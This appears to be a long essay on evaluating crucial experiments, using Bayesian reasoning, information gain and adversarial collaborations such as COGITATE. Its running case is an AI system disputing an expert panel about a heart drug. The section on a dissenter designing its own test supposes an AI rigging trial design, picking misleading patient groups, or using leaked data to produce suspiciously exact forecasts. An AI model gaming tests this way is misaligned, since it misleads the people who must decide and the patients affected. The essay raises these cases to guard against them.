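The evidence for Platt's method is thin. He looked for what two successful fields had in common, but didn't compare laboratories that used the method with laboratories that didn't. His examples also come from subjects where experiments can give a clean result. The method depends heavily on this, as an experiment he admired, proposed by Francis Bacon, shows. Bacon wanted to know whether bodies are heavy by their own nature or because the Earth attracts them. He suggested carrying a pendulum clock and a spring clock up a tall steeple, where the pendulum clock should run slower if the Earth's attraction weakens with distance. The logic is sound, but at the top of a 100-metre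 steeple a pendulum clock would lose only about 1.4 seconds a day, and the clocks of Bacon's time could be wrong by minutes, so the experiment would probably have given no answer or the wrong one.

### Why no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself

Someone who believed in the Earth's attraction but saw no difference on the steeple could have blamed the clocks. The French physicist Pierre Duhem thought that a failed prediction can always be explained away like this. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) quotes his claim that a physicist can never test an isolated hypothesis, "but only a whole group of hypotheses". In the heart trial, the panel's prediction of fewer deaths follows from the assumption that the drug works, together with the auxiliary assumptions that the patients took their pills, the pharmacy sent the right ones, the dose was high enough, and the hospitals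 recorded deaths properly. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

Duhem's argument started a long tradition of thinking that crucial experiments are impossible. Weber (2009) replies in *The Crux of Crucial Experiments* that the argument assumes experimental science may use only deductive reasoning. Duhem is right that an experiment can't give the director proof, but it can greatly change the odds if the director also puts probabilities on the auxiliary assumptions.

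Suppose that before a new trial, the director shares the panel's 90% confidence in the drug and so gives the AI system's view that the drug does nothing a probability of 10%. A null result (no significant difference in deaths) has a probability of 0.9 if the system is right and 0.1 if the experts are. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a null result would raise the probability of the system's view from 10% to 50% (from odds of 1:9 to 1:1). A positive result would lower it to about 1.2%.

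The trial could also have a 30% chance of being faulty, perhaps because the pharmacy mixed up the pills, in which case its result would be a coin toss.

Probability of a null result if the system is right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

Probability of a null result if the experts are right: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

The ratio drops to about 3.5, and the same null result raises the probability that the system's view is right only to about 28%. It also raises the probability that the trial was faulty from 30% to 54%, so the panel may be reasoning well if it blames the pharmacy for a null result.

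Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, derives a general rule for dividing the blame for a failed test between the theory and the experiment. Suppose a theory fails a test that its main rival passes, and a fault in the experiment would have produced the same result whichever theory is true. Then the theory's odds relative to its rival are multiplied by the prior probability of a fault. With a 30% chance of a fault, a panel that gave the theory odds of 9 to 1 before the test would give it 2.7 to 1 afterward, a probability of 73%.

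When the rival theories fail as well, the blame can fall almost entirely on an auxiliary assumption instead of the main theory. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams found a mathematical mistake in Pierre-Simon Laplace's explanation of the Moon's observed speeding-up, and astronomers had to accept that Newtonian mechanics didn't fully account for it. They treated this as a minor embarrassment, which looks like dogmatism. Dorling supposes that an astronomer gave Newton's theory a 90% chance of being right, and gave a 60% chance to the auxiliary assumption that influences such as tidal friction were too small to matter. Because nearly all the rival theories had the same problem, he estimates that only 2% of the probability on Newton's rivals belonged to theories that would have predicted the effect. On those figures, the discrepancy lowers the probability of Newton's theory from 90% to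 89.7%, and that of the tidal assumption from 60% to 0.3%.

An anomaly in the experts' position is poor evidence for an AI dissenter's view unless that view predicted it.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argued in 1997 that the Bayesian reply does not identify which hypothesis to reject, and that scientists solve the problem by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately from the main one. The director can use both approaches. Blood tests would show whether patients had the drug in their bodies, and if such checks ruled out every fault, a null result would again have a ratio of 9. The Bayesian calculation shows him how much the checks matter, since they make the difference between 28% and 50%.

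### Expected information gain

The standard measure of what an experiment promises comes from Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, who took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If a claim has probability p, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Expected information gain is the average reduction in uncertainty expected from an experiment before anyone runs it. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit for a fair coin toss, 0 for a certainty, and 0.469 bits for a view with a 10% chance of being right.

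For the sound trial, the probability of a null result is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. That result would leave the system's view at 50%, with an uncertainty of 1 bit. A positive result has a probability of 0.82 and would leave an uncertainty of 0.095 bits. So

expected information gain = 0.469 − (0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.095) ≈ 0.21 bits

On average, then, the trial removes a little under half of the director's uncertainty. The null result, however, would leave him less certain than he was, because it would undermine a belief he was fairly sure of. The 30% chance of a fault reduces the expected gain to 0.09 bits.

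*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that expected information gain is the value of an experiment to a forecaster who will be judged by the log score. If the director has to state a probability that the drug works, he should expect seeing the trial results first to improve his score by 0.21 bits.

There are other measures of how informative an experiment is, but Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, finds no general agreement on which are valid. He argues that any measure that meets some minimal requirements amounts to a measure of how much the likelihood ratio varies from one possible result to another.

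The expected number of bits depends on the prior confidence of whoever calculates it. An AI system that gives its own view an 80% probability would expect 0.36 bits from the same sound trial, because it is less sure of its view than the director is of the panel's. The calculation also relies on an accurate description of the trial. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, warn that the method works only as well as the assumed model matches reality, and say that rougher methods can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

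The truth may also be something neither side has thought of. For example, the drug might save smokers and harm everyone else, so that its average effect is close to zero. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes an AI system that chooses experiments by their approximate expected information gain and looks for new hypotheses when its best one predicts the data badly. The director could at least assign a few per cent probability to "neither" and ask both sides beforehand what pattern of results would make them abandon both views.

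### Testing where the predictions differ most

In 1965 the statisticians William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed running an experiment under the conditions that maximize the squared difference between two models' predictions. Schwaab and colleagues (2006) show that with more than two models, one adds up the squared differences over every pair. According to *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022), the rule's weakness is that it assumes the same amount of measurement error under all conditions. George Box and William Hill dealt with this in 1967 by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a forecaster's expected lead in log score.

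The choice of patients shows the effect most clearly. Suppose the director can afford to enrol 1,000 patients who get the drug and 1,000 who don't, and must decide which patients to choose. The AI system predicts that the drug will make no difference in any group of patients.

| Patients | Deaths in a year without the drug | Deaths with it, on the panel's view | Gap | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
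|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4% | 3% | 1 point | 0.8 points | 1.2 |
| High risk | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 1.7 points | 2.9 |
| Over 85 | 50% | 44% | 6 points | 2.2 points | 2.7 |

Under Hunter and Reiner's rule, the trial would enrol the over-85s. Relative to noise, high-risk patients would separate the two views slightly better than the over-85s. Low-risk patients would do much worse, and a trial would need about six times as many of them to separate the views equally well.

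Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov proposed another idea, T-optimality, in 1975. They fix one model, adjust its rival to match it as closely as possible, and test where a difference remains. Suppose the panel thinks the drug's benefit grows in proportion to the dose, up to 200 mg, while the AI system thinks it levels off at some dose no higher than 150 mg. A test at 100 mg could separate the two views if the system put the levelling-off point at 60 mg, but after an unfavourable result the system could move that point to 120 mg and match the panel's prediction. The director should instead test at 200 mg, where the panel expects at least a third more benefit than the system could predict with any levelling-off point in its range.

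According to *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014), such designs roughly maximise the power of a test of one model against the other, and the best design depends on the exact numbers assumed for the fixed model. The panel would therefore have to say how much benefit it expects per milligram.

Telling models apart differs from measuring something accurately, although *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) points out that the two are intertwined. A huge trial at the usual dose of 100 mg would measure the benefit at that dose very precisely but might not help resolve the dispute about higher doses.

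### What a result is worth to a decision

Lindley meant his measure for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach decisions. The director has a decision to make, and for him the relevant quantity is the value of information: how much better he can expect to do by deciding after the result instead of before it. (Murphy treats expected information gain as a special case of this. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, keep information and value as separate terms in their account of how an agent chooses its actions.)

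Let V be the loss from either mistake, buying a useless drug or dropping one that works. Without a trial, the director keeps buying, with an expected loss of 0.1V. If he runs the sound trial and the result is positive, he still keeps buying. After a null result, his probability that the drug works is 50%, so he loses 0.5V on average whether he keeps the drug or drops it. Neither result gives him a reason to change course, so the trial has no value for this decision, even though it provides 0.21 bits of information on average.

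A somewhat better trial can change the director's decision. If a null result has a probability of 0.95 when the system is right and 0.05 when the experts are, the expected gain rises only to 0.30 bits, but a null result now raises the probability that the system is right to 68%, so the director should drop the drug. He will wrongly drop it with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and wrongly keep it with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The trial cuts his expected loss from 0.1V to 0.05V, so he should pay up to 0.05V for it.

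That value is easily lost. If dropping a drug that works is three times as bad as buying a useless one, the director needs to be more than 75% sure that the drug is useless before he drops it. A null result makes him only 68% sure, so the better trial is worthless too. A 30% chance that the trial was faulty would also remove the value, because it would leave the system's view at 33% after a null result. In that case, adding an auditor who could tell for certain whether the trial was sound would make the trial and audit together worth up to 0.035V, and the director would need to hire the auditor only after a null result.

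### Cheap tests before expensive ones

A trial that is worthless alone can still be worth running if it might lead to another one. Suppose a national health service faces the same choice, and a mistake in either direction would cost it €1 billion, spread evenly over ten years. The trial with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 costs €12 million. The one with 0.95 and 0.05 needs about two-thirds more patients and costs €20 million. An alternative is to analyse old patient records for €200,000, which would show no benefit with probability 0.7 if the system is right and 0.3 if the experts are.

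| Plan | Value of better decisions | Expected cost | Net value if results are immediate | Net value if each trial takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One smaller trial | €0 | €12m | −€12m | −€12m |
| A smaller trial, repeated if the result is null | €72m | €14m | €58m | about €0 |
| One larger trial | €50m | €20m | €30m | €10m |
| Patient records, then the larger trial if they show no benefit | €53m | €7m | €46m | €25m |

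The smaller trial has an 18% chance of moving the health service's estimate to 50%, where a repeat would be extremely useful. That makes the repeated trial the best plan if results are immediate. But under that plan the health service would drop the drug only after two null results, in year eight, when most of the money has already been spent.

Looking at patient records first cuts the chance of needing the expensive trial to 34%. It has a price, since if the drug really is useless, there is a 30% chance that the records will wrongly put an end to the inquiry. (The figures also assume that the records and the trials have no faults in common. If heart deaths are badly recorded everywhere, a second null result adds much less than the table says.)

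An AI system could propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, so somebody will have to rank them. Ranking by bits would put the smaller trial, at 0.21, far above the patient records, at 0.04. Ranking by the value of each test alone would give both zero. The health service would do better to rank whole plans, including what it would do after each result. Rainforth and colleagues say that choosing each experiment in light of earlier results usually works better than fixing them all at the start. But the traditional way to do this is to plan only one step ahead, which would miss a cheap test that is valuable only because of what follows it.

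Ranking experiments precisely only matters when they are expensive. According to Platt, physicists had to debate every experiment ahead of time partly because of the million-dollar cost of running particle accelerators. But one of the crucial tests of whether certain particle reactions respect mirror symmetry needed no such debate. Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich thought of it over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and had the answer by four in the morning. If an AI dissenter proposes an experiment that is this easy to run, someone should run it without first ranking it precisely against others.

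### Who should pay

A hospital that stands to lose €5 million from a mistake should pay no more than €250,000 for the larger trial. Two hundred such hospitals should together be willing to pay up to €50 million, but each would prefer the others to pay. The natural payer is therefore a body that decides for all of them, or a public research funder.

The drug's manufacturer has little reason to pay for the larger trial, since the panel already recommends its product. The AI system's developer does have a reason, and it could put down a deposit that it loses if the trial comes out positive. Like the contract based on Brier scores, the deposit would deter a developer that privately agrees with the panel. Making the developer pay for the whole trial would probably be a mistake, because small developers with good systems couldn't afford to challenge the panel, and whoever pays for a trial tends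 to get a say in its design.

Patients would also be harmed. By the panel's figures, 50 of the 1,000 people in the high-risk group who go without the drug would die when they could have lived. It isn't obvious that any saving in the health service's budget would make up for those deaths.

### When nobody can run the trial

An ethics committee might well refuse to let doctors withhold a drug that they are 90% sure saves lives. The director can then look for weaker tests. Doctors might agree to stop the drug at random in patients who have taken it for years, if the panel itself is unsure whether it still helps them. Or a factory fire might have left some hospitals without the drug for six months while others had plenty, so that their death rates can be compared. Each substitute requires its own auxiliary assumptions. For example, the hospital comparison assumes that the hospitals were otherwise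 similar, but those that ran out may have been badly managed ones, where more patients die anyway.

Testing predictions on existing data that nobody has analysed is often the cheapest option, and it doesn't require waiting for events. But it is hard to be sure that nobody has looked at the data. If the AI system has already seen the records, or a summary of them in its training data, it may be recalling the result rather than predicting it. It is safer for a custodian to hold the records and run the analysis after both sides have preregistered their predictions and the method.

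Such analysis can't settle every dispute. If doctors tend to give the drug to their sickest patients, a useful drug can look useless in the records. Murphy makes the general point that several explanations can fit passive data, and that an intervention would distinguish between them. This needn't take many interventions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2005 proof by Frederick Eberhardt and colleagues that log₂ N + 1 experiments, or eight for 100 variables, are enough to identify every causal relation among N variables, provided that each experiment can manipulate many variables at once.

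This helps a biologist who works with cells in a dish. It doesn't help much in economics, because no central bank will set interest rates at random to test an AI system's claim, or in climate science, because there is only one climate. In those fields, a dissenting AI system has to rely on forecasts or on experiments that test one step in its argument.

### A dissenter that designs its own test

An AI system that proposes the experiment might choose one that favours its own view. Platt quotes the geologist T. C. Chamberlin on a similar bias in scientists who feel a parent's affection for their theories and start pressing the facts to fit them. An AI system may have no such feelings, but training that rewarded it for winning arguments could have much the same effect, and so could its developer's commercial interests.

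Dorling remarks that one can hardly design an experiment that will confirm one's own theory whatever the result, at least if the judge calculates the probabilities properly. The system therefore can't rig the test in this way. In the sound trial, the director has an 18% chance of ending at 50% confidence and an 82% chance of ending at 1.2%. The weighted average is the 10% he started with, and it would be the same for any other design.

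But a director who gets the likelihoods wrong has no such protection. Suppose the system proposes a small, short trial with only a 30% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 5% chance of a false positive. A null result should raise the probability he gives the system's view from 10% to 13%. If he treats that result like a null from the sound trial, he will raise it to 50%.

The usual reply is that both sides must commit to an interpretation beforehand. Each writes down the probability of every possible result if the drug works and if it does nothing. This exposes the weak trial before anyone pays for it, because the panel will give a null result a probability of 0.7 even if the drug works. It also reveals honest disagreements. Suppose that for the sound trial, the system puts the probability of a null result if the drug works at 0.1, while the panel, worried that patients will forget their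 pills, puts it at 0.4. A null result would then raise the probability that the system is right to 50% on the system's figures, but only to 20% on the panel's. The director can see in advance that the trial won't end the argument, and spend some of the money on checking that patients take their pills.

The commitments need to cover more than success and failure. In the Einstein–de Haas experiment, physicists tested whether tiny circulating electric currents cause magnetism, and the result was off from the prediction by a factor of two. They still took it as strong support, and Dorling thinks they were right, because anything like that result would have been very improbable without such currents. If they had agreed beforehand to accept the theory only if the number was exactly right, they would have had to count the experiment against it.

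A result can also be too good to trust. If a self-declared psychic guessed a thousand playing cards without a mistake, Dorling would take it as a sign of cheating, since even people who believe in psychic powers say those powers are unreliable. Similarly, if the AI system had access to the trial's database and its forecast was correct to two decimal places for every subgroup, the director should call in an investigator before he drops the drug.

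Prior commitment gives less protection against a misleading choice of patients. The system could propose a trial in people over 85, so many of whom die of other causes that the drug may do little, and then treat a valid null result as settling whether the drug works in 60-year-olds. The parties should also state which patients the disputed claim covers and how much a result in one group should change anyone's opinion about another.

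Nor can they foresee every fault. After a null result, the panel may discover that half of the patients were also taking a herbal remedy that blocks the drug. Ignoring this would be silly, and accepting every such discovery would make the commitments pointless. One workable rule is to put the complaint to outside specialists who don't know how the trial came out, and ask them whether it invalidates the result. (Rival theorists of consciousness signed up to predictions in advance for a joint experiment, the COGITATE study, and still disagreed about what the results meant.)

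Platt's question suggests a way to divide the work. The AI system proposes the experiments, because it claims to know something new. The experts list every auxiliary assumption they would blame for a null result, with a probability for each. An independent team picks the trial and checks the items on the list while it runs. If the experts put only 2% on a pharmacy mix-up and the pharmacy's records are in order, they will find it hard to blame a null result on the pharmacy afterwards.

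## Bets and joint experiments between human rivals

Rival scientists have sometimes named a test before anyone knew the result, then run it or waited for the outcome, as the hospital director would like his two sides to do. A few of these tests distinguished the rival views very well, but the losers rarely said they had been wrong.

### A bright spot and an eclipse

In 1818 the French Academy of Sciences held a prize competition on diffraction, the way light spreads around the edges of objects. Augustin Fresnel, a young engineer, entered a theory that treated light as a wave. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, thought that light consisted of particles. He worked out that Fresnel's theory predicted a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disc, as bright as if the disc weren't there, which seemed ridiculous. In the wave theory, the spot appears because waves from every point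 on the rim travel the same distance to the centre and reinforce one another. Another judge, François Arago, tested this with a metal disc two millimetres wide and saw the spot.

This was an unusually good test because Fresnel couldn't pick a safe prediction. An opponent picked it for him and expected it to fail. The wave theory made the spot practically certain and nobody had derived it from the particle theory, so the likelihood ratio in favor of the wave theory was very large. The affair took months, and Fresnel won the prize in 1819. But the philosopher John Worrall, in *Fresnel, Poisson and the White Spot* (1989), argues that the judges gave the spot rather little weight in their report, and that it didn't persuade Poisson to accept the wave theory.

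Testing Einstein's prediction about starlight, Popper's favourite example, took longer and gave a messier result. General relativity implies that the Sun's gravity shifts the apparent position of a star at its edge by 1.75 arcseconds. If light falls as Newton's theory says other things do, the shift should be half as big, about 0.87. During the eclipse of May 1919, British astronomers photographed the stars around the Sun from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe, off West Africa. *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) reported 1.98 arcseconds from a small telescope at Sobral and 1.61 from Príncipe. A larger telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to Newton's figure, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were blurred, probably by the Sun's heat on a mirror.

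If the errors were as small as the astronomers stated and followed the usual bell curve, the Príncipe plates favour Einstein over Newton by only about 4 to 1, while the small telescope at Sobral favours him by more than 100 million to 1. The Sobral ratio is too high to believe, because another instrument at the same site had just gone wrong. If the small telescope had a 10% chance of a fault that could have produced any shift between 0 and 3 arcseconds, its ratio drops to about 27 to 1.

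That is still strong evidence, but only if the astronomers were right to discount the larger telescope. They made that decision after seeing the numbers, and Eddington already believed Einstein's theory. The decision has held up. When British astronomers remeasured the Sobral plates with modern equipment in the 1970s, the larger telescope gave about 1.55 arcseconds. If the astronomers had agreed on a written rule about blurred images before the eclipse, they would have avoided decades of suspicion.

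The announcement came four years after Einstein published his figure. It persuaded many physicists, but not all. When the Nobel committee gave Einstein the prize for 1921, it cited his law of the photoelectric effect and left relativity out. Einstein had also been lucky with the timing. In 1911 he had predicted only half the correct shift, and German astronomers travelled to Crimea in 1914 to test that prediction, but the First World War broke out before the eclipse. If they had succeeded, Einstein would have failed his first test, even though he was on the way to a better theory. An AI dissenter could likewise be right about a drug but fail a test because it had worked out the consequences badly.

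### Bets on metals and temperatures

In the 1970s the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that a growing population would run short of raw materials. The economist Julian Simon thought that people would keep finding ways to make raw materials cheaper. He offered a bet and let Ehrlich choose the materials. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. The price fell by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

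Simon was partly lucky. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill? An Examination of the Ehrlich–Simon Bet*, replayed the bet over the ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about three in five of them. Simon would have won again in the 1990s, but he would have lost heavily in the 2000s, when demand from China drove metal prices up. (This doesn't vindicate Ehrlich either. Periods that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so a century contains only ten separate results, and a score of six to four is close to a coin toss.)

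A single decade of metal prices is therefore weak evidence about whether the world is running out of resources. Suppose Ehrlich's view gave rising prices an 80% chance and Simon's gave them 40%. The fall in prices was then three times as probable on Simon's view, which would move an undecided observer from 50% to 75% confidence in that view. Ehrlich didn't change his mind. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off a skyscraper and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that everything is fine so far. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on fifteen environmental trends. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on human welfare, so fifteen years after the first bet the two sides still hadn't agreed on which question mattered.

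James Annan, a British climate scientist, made a better-designed bet in 2005. Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, solar physicists in Irkutsk, believed that the Sun controls the climate and was about to become less active, so the Earth would cool. They bet Annan $10,000 that the average global temperature in 2012–2017 would be lower than in 1998–2003.

The middles of those two periods are 14 years apart. At the usual estimate of about 0.2°C of warming per decade, Annan could expect a rise of 0.28°C, and averaging over six years removes much of the year-to-year variation. A warming trend was therefore very likely to show up, unlike a trend in metal prices over one decade. The physicists were right that the Sun would become less active, but the Earth still warmed by roughly a quarter of a degree. Annan won after twelve years but, according to him, the physicists didn't pay.

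Negotiating a bet can also reveal what people believe. Annan had earlier approached Richard Lindzen, an American climatologist who doubted forecasts of large warming. By Annan's account, Lindzen would bet on cooling only at odds of 50 to 1, which would suit someone who gave cooling about a 2% chance. Lindzen disputed this and said he had asked for 2 to 1 on a different question. They would have had less to dispute if they had written down their probabilities before they negotiated stakes.

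In the longest of these bets, made in 1998, the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that scientists would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) describes Koch conceding on a stage in New York and handing over a bottle of Madeira. He changed his mind in public, which almost nobody else in these stories did, but the bet was only about how fast research would go. Chalmers would have won whether every theory of consciousness was false or the right one needed another ten years, so the result didn't favour any theory over its rivals.

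### Designing the test together

Koch conceded partly because of an adversarial collaboration, a much more ambitious test in which he and Chalmers both took part. In this kind of study, rival camps design the test together and agree beforehand what each result would mean.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered joint experiments between rivals after a bad experience with ordinary disputes. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, he recalls a long argument with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He kept designing experiments to challenge her view, and she kept explaining away the results. Eventually she lost patience and devised a critical test of his view, which he agreed to. The results came out as she had expected, and he rejected them. He calls this sudden ingenuity in defending a theory the 15-point effect, because bad news seems to raise the theorist's IQ.

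According to *adversarial collaboration dispute protocol*, rivals using the protocol that Kahneman later worked out with Ralph Hertwig and Barbara Mellers choose a neutral arbiter, agree on an experiment that would distinguish their hypotheses, and say in advance what results would change their minds. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* adds that they commit to publishing jointly, whoever turns out to be right. Hertwig and Kahneman used the protocol to investigate why people often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, even though this is impossible. Hertwig suspected that people were misreading the word "and".

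The method has had at least one clear success. In the 1980s Gary Latham kept finding that people work just as hard towards assigned goals as towards goals they helped to set, while Miriam Erez kept finding that they don't. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they designed a series of joint experiments and traced most of the difference to the instructions. Latham's experimenters had explained why the goal was reasonable, while Erez's had announced it curtly. Both had run their experiments correctly but had unknowingly tested different things, which neither could easily have discovered alone.

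### COGITATE

COGITATE, the test that involved Koch and Chalmers, compared two theories of consciousness. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues published the results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025).

Global neuronal workspace theory, championed by Stanislas Dehaene, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when a network of brain areas broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important to that network. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. The mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly, so the rivals settled for testing where and when each theory predicts brain activity. As Ferrante and colleagues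 admit, this lets theorists respond to a failed prediction by revising their anatomical claims and keeping the core.

The volunteers looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for particular targets. For many of the analyses, the researchers used pictures that had nothing to do with the current task, so that they wouldn't mistake a decision about pressing a button for consciousness of the picture. They tested 256 people, with three methods that have different weaknesses:

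- Functional magnetic resonance imaging (120 people) follows blood flow, and is precise about place but slow.
- Magnetoencephalography (102 people) picks up magnetic fields, and is fast but vaguer about place.
- Electrodes inside the skull (34 epilepsy patients) are precise about both, but only where surgeons have put them.

Both camps endorsed the predictions and the pass-or-fail criteria, and the team preregistered them. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. For the two scanning methods, they used a third of the data to choose the analysis, then applied it to the rest.

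| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Which areas hold information about what a person sees? | The back, with nothing extra from the front. The data agreed. | The front must hold it too. It held the kind of picture, but almost nothing about which way a face was turned. |
| What happens while the picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This passed, though information about orientation faded. | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears. Only the first response showed up. |
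| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. The data showed only brief synchrony. | The front and the specialised visual areas, briefly. The preregistered measure found none, though another measure did. |

The clearest failure was that none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex showed the predicted response when a picture disappeared. The same analysis found that response at ten electrodes in visual areas, and 99 prefrontal electrodes responded when a picture appeared, so insensitive equipment is an unlikely explanation. Integrated information theory did better on timing, but the evidence was thin, since only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture was shown.

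Some of the successes did little to distinguish the theories. Integrated information theory correctly predicted that adding data from the front of the brain wouldn't help a computer tell what a person was looking at. But workspace theory predicts the same thing, because on that theory the front of the brain broadcasts information without adding any. Relative scoring gives no credit for a success that both theories predict.

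The failures also did little to separate the theories. Suppose each theory implied an 80% chance that its own boldest prediction would succeed and a 30% chance that its rival's would, and that the two outcomes were independent. Both predictions would then fail with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 whichever theory was true, so the likelihood ratio between the theories would be 1. Someone who believed neither theory and gave each prediction a 30% chance would have put the probability of a double failure at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The double failure should then have made an observer less confident in both theories, without showing which of the two was better.

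These percentages are invented, because the rivals had agreed on pass/fail criteria rather than probabilities. Ferrante and colleagues give no verdict. They call for a formal way of combining the evidence and invite readers to weigh the results themselves. A reader who isn't a neuroscientist can't do this any better than the hospital director can judge a dispute among cardiologists.

The project took about seven years. The team's own history, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, traces it from a meeting in Seattle in 2018, through the pandemic, to publication in April 2025. The Templeton World Charity Foundation provided funding. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the full plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), two years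 before the results appeared in *Nature*.

### The argument over the results

*Rethinking Consciousness* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2025) reports that everyone had agreed beforehand to accept any outcome. They accepted the data but did not agree on how to interpret it.

Proponents of integrated information theory took the results as broadly favourable. They pointed out that only 12 electrodes covered the early visual areas, where they had predicted synchrony that the study did not find, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the team had loosened the preregistered rule for choosing which electrodes to analyse. Ferrante and colleagues had done so because there were so few electrodes, and they reported similar results with a stricter selection.

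The complaint that too few electrodes covered the visual areas may well be right. Both sides could have foreseen this problem, because surgeons place the electrodes to treat epilepsy and anyone can count them before looking at the recordings. If the theorists had put a probability on it in 2019, readers would now know how far to discount the failure. The retreat to lower frequencies, however, is a new prediction and deserves credit only if a later experiment confirms it.

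Outsiders objected that the experiment had tested the wrong things. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, reviewed the paper negatively for *Nature*. According to The New York Times (2025), he argued that the team hadn't specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. He then helped write an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience, and 124 experts signed it in September 2023. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the letter had "much fervor and little fact".

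Calling the theory pseudoscience seems a strange response to an experiment in which one of its predictions failed. But the critics also had a better point. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who sided with them, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions. Ferrante and colleagues partly agree: several theories place consciousness at the back of the brain, and some others make the same predictions as the workspace theory about the front. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) center their review, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, on this problem. They argue that an adversarial test counts against a class of prediction rather than a theory, so competing theories can all lose support without anyone learning which to prefer.

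Hardly anybody on either side appears to have changed their mind. Lau observed in 2025 that the challenges didn't seem to have affected the theories. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, published a paper in October 2026 concluding that grand theories of consciousness had not proved their worth. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex who admired the study, told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that other people change their minds.

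### Later studies of consciousness

INTREPID, a second large collaboration and one of five that the Templeton foundation has funded, has tried to fix some of this. It compares integrated information theory with two others: neurorepresentationalism, which grounds experience in the brain's modelling of the world, and a theory based on active inference. The latter says that what a person consciously sees can change only if they actively look or attend.

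*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment designed to test active inference theory. A moving background can make a stationary dot vanish from awareness while it remains on the screen. In the active condition, volunteers move their eyes to where they last saw the dot. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while a computer shifts the picture to match earlier recorded eye movements, so that the same image falls on the eye. The theory predicts that the dot will reappear sooner in the active condition.

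Each theorist must make a prediction for every experiment and say how confident they are in it. The experiment on active inference shows why confidence matters. Active inference predicts that the dot will return sooner, while the rival theories either allow for the same result or expect no change, but hold those predictions weakly. A failed prediction could therefore count against active inference much more strongly than a success could support it. Suppose active inference gives a sooner return a 95% probability and a rival gives it 60%. A sooner return would favour active inference by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, while any other result would favour the rival by a ratio of 8.

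INTREPID therefore runs several experiments, each aimed mainly at one theory. For example, *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* tests integrated information theory's prediction that connections between brain cells can distort a person's sense of space even when the cells are silent. The teams plan to combine the results in a final Bayesian comparison, and Robinson and colleagues ask readers not to judge the outcome before then. That could take a while, since the planning workshops took place in 2020 and the eye-movement experiment was still collecting data at the end of 2025.

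The three theories' leading proponents have at least written a joint review of how their ideas differ, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, 2025). *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test COGITATE's two theories in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can choose where to place the electrodes.

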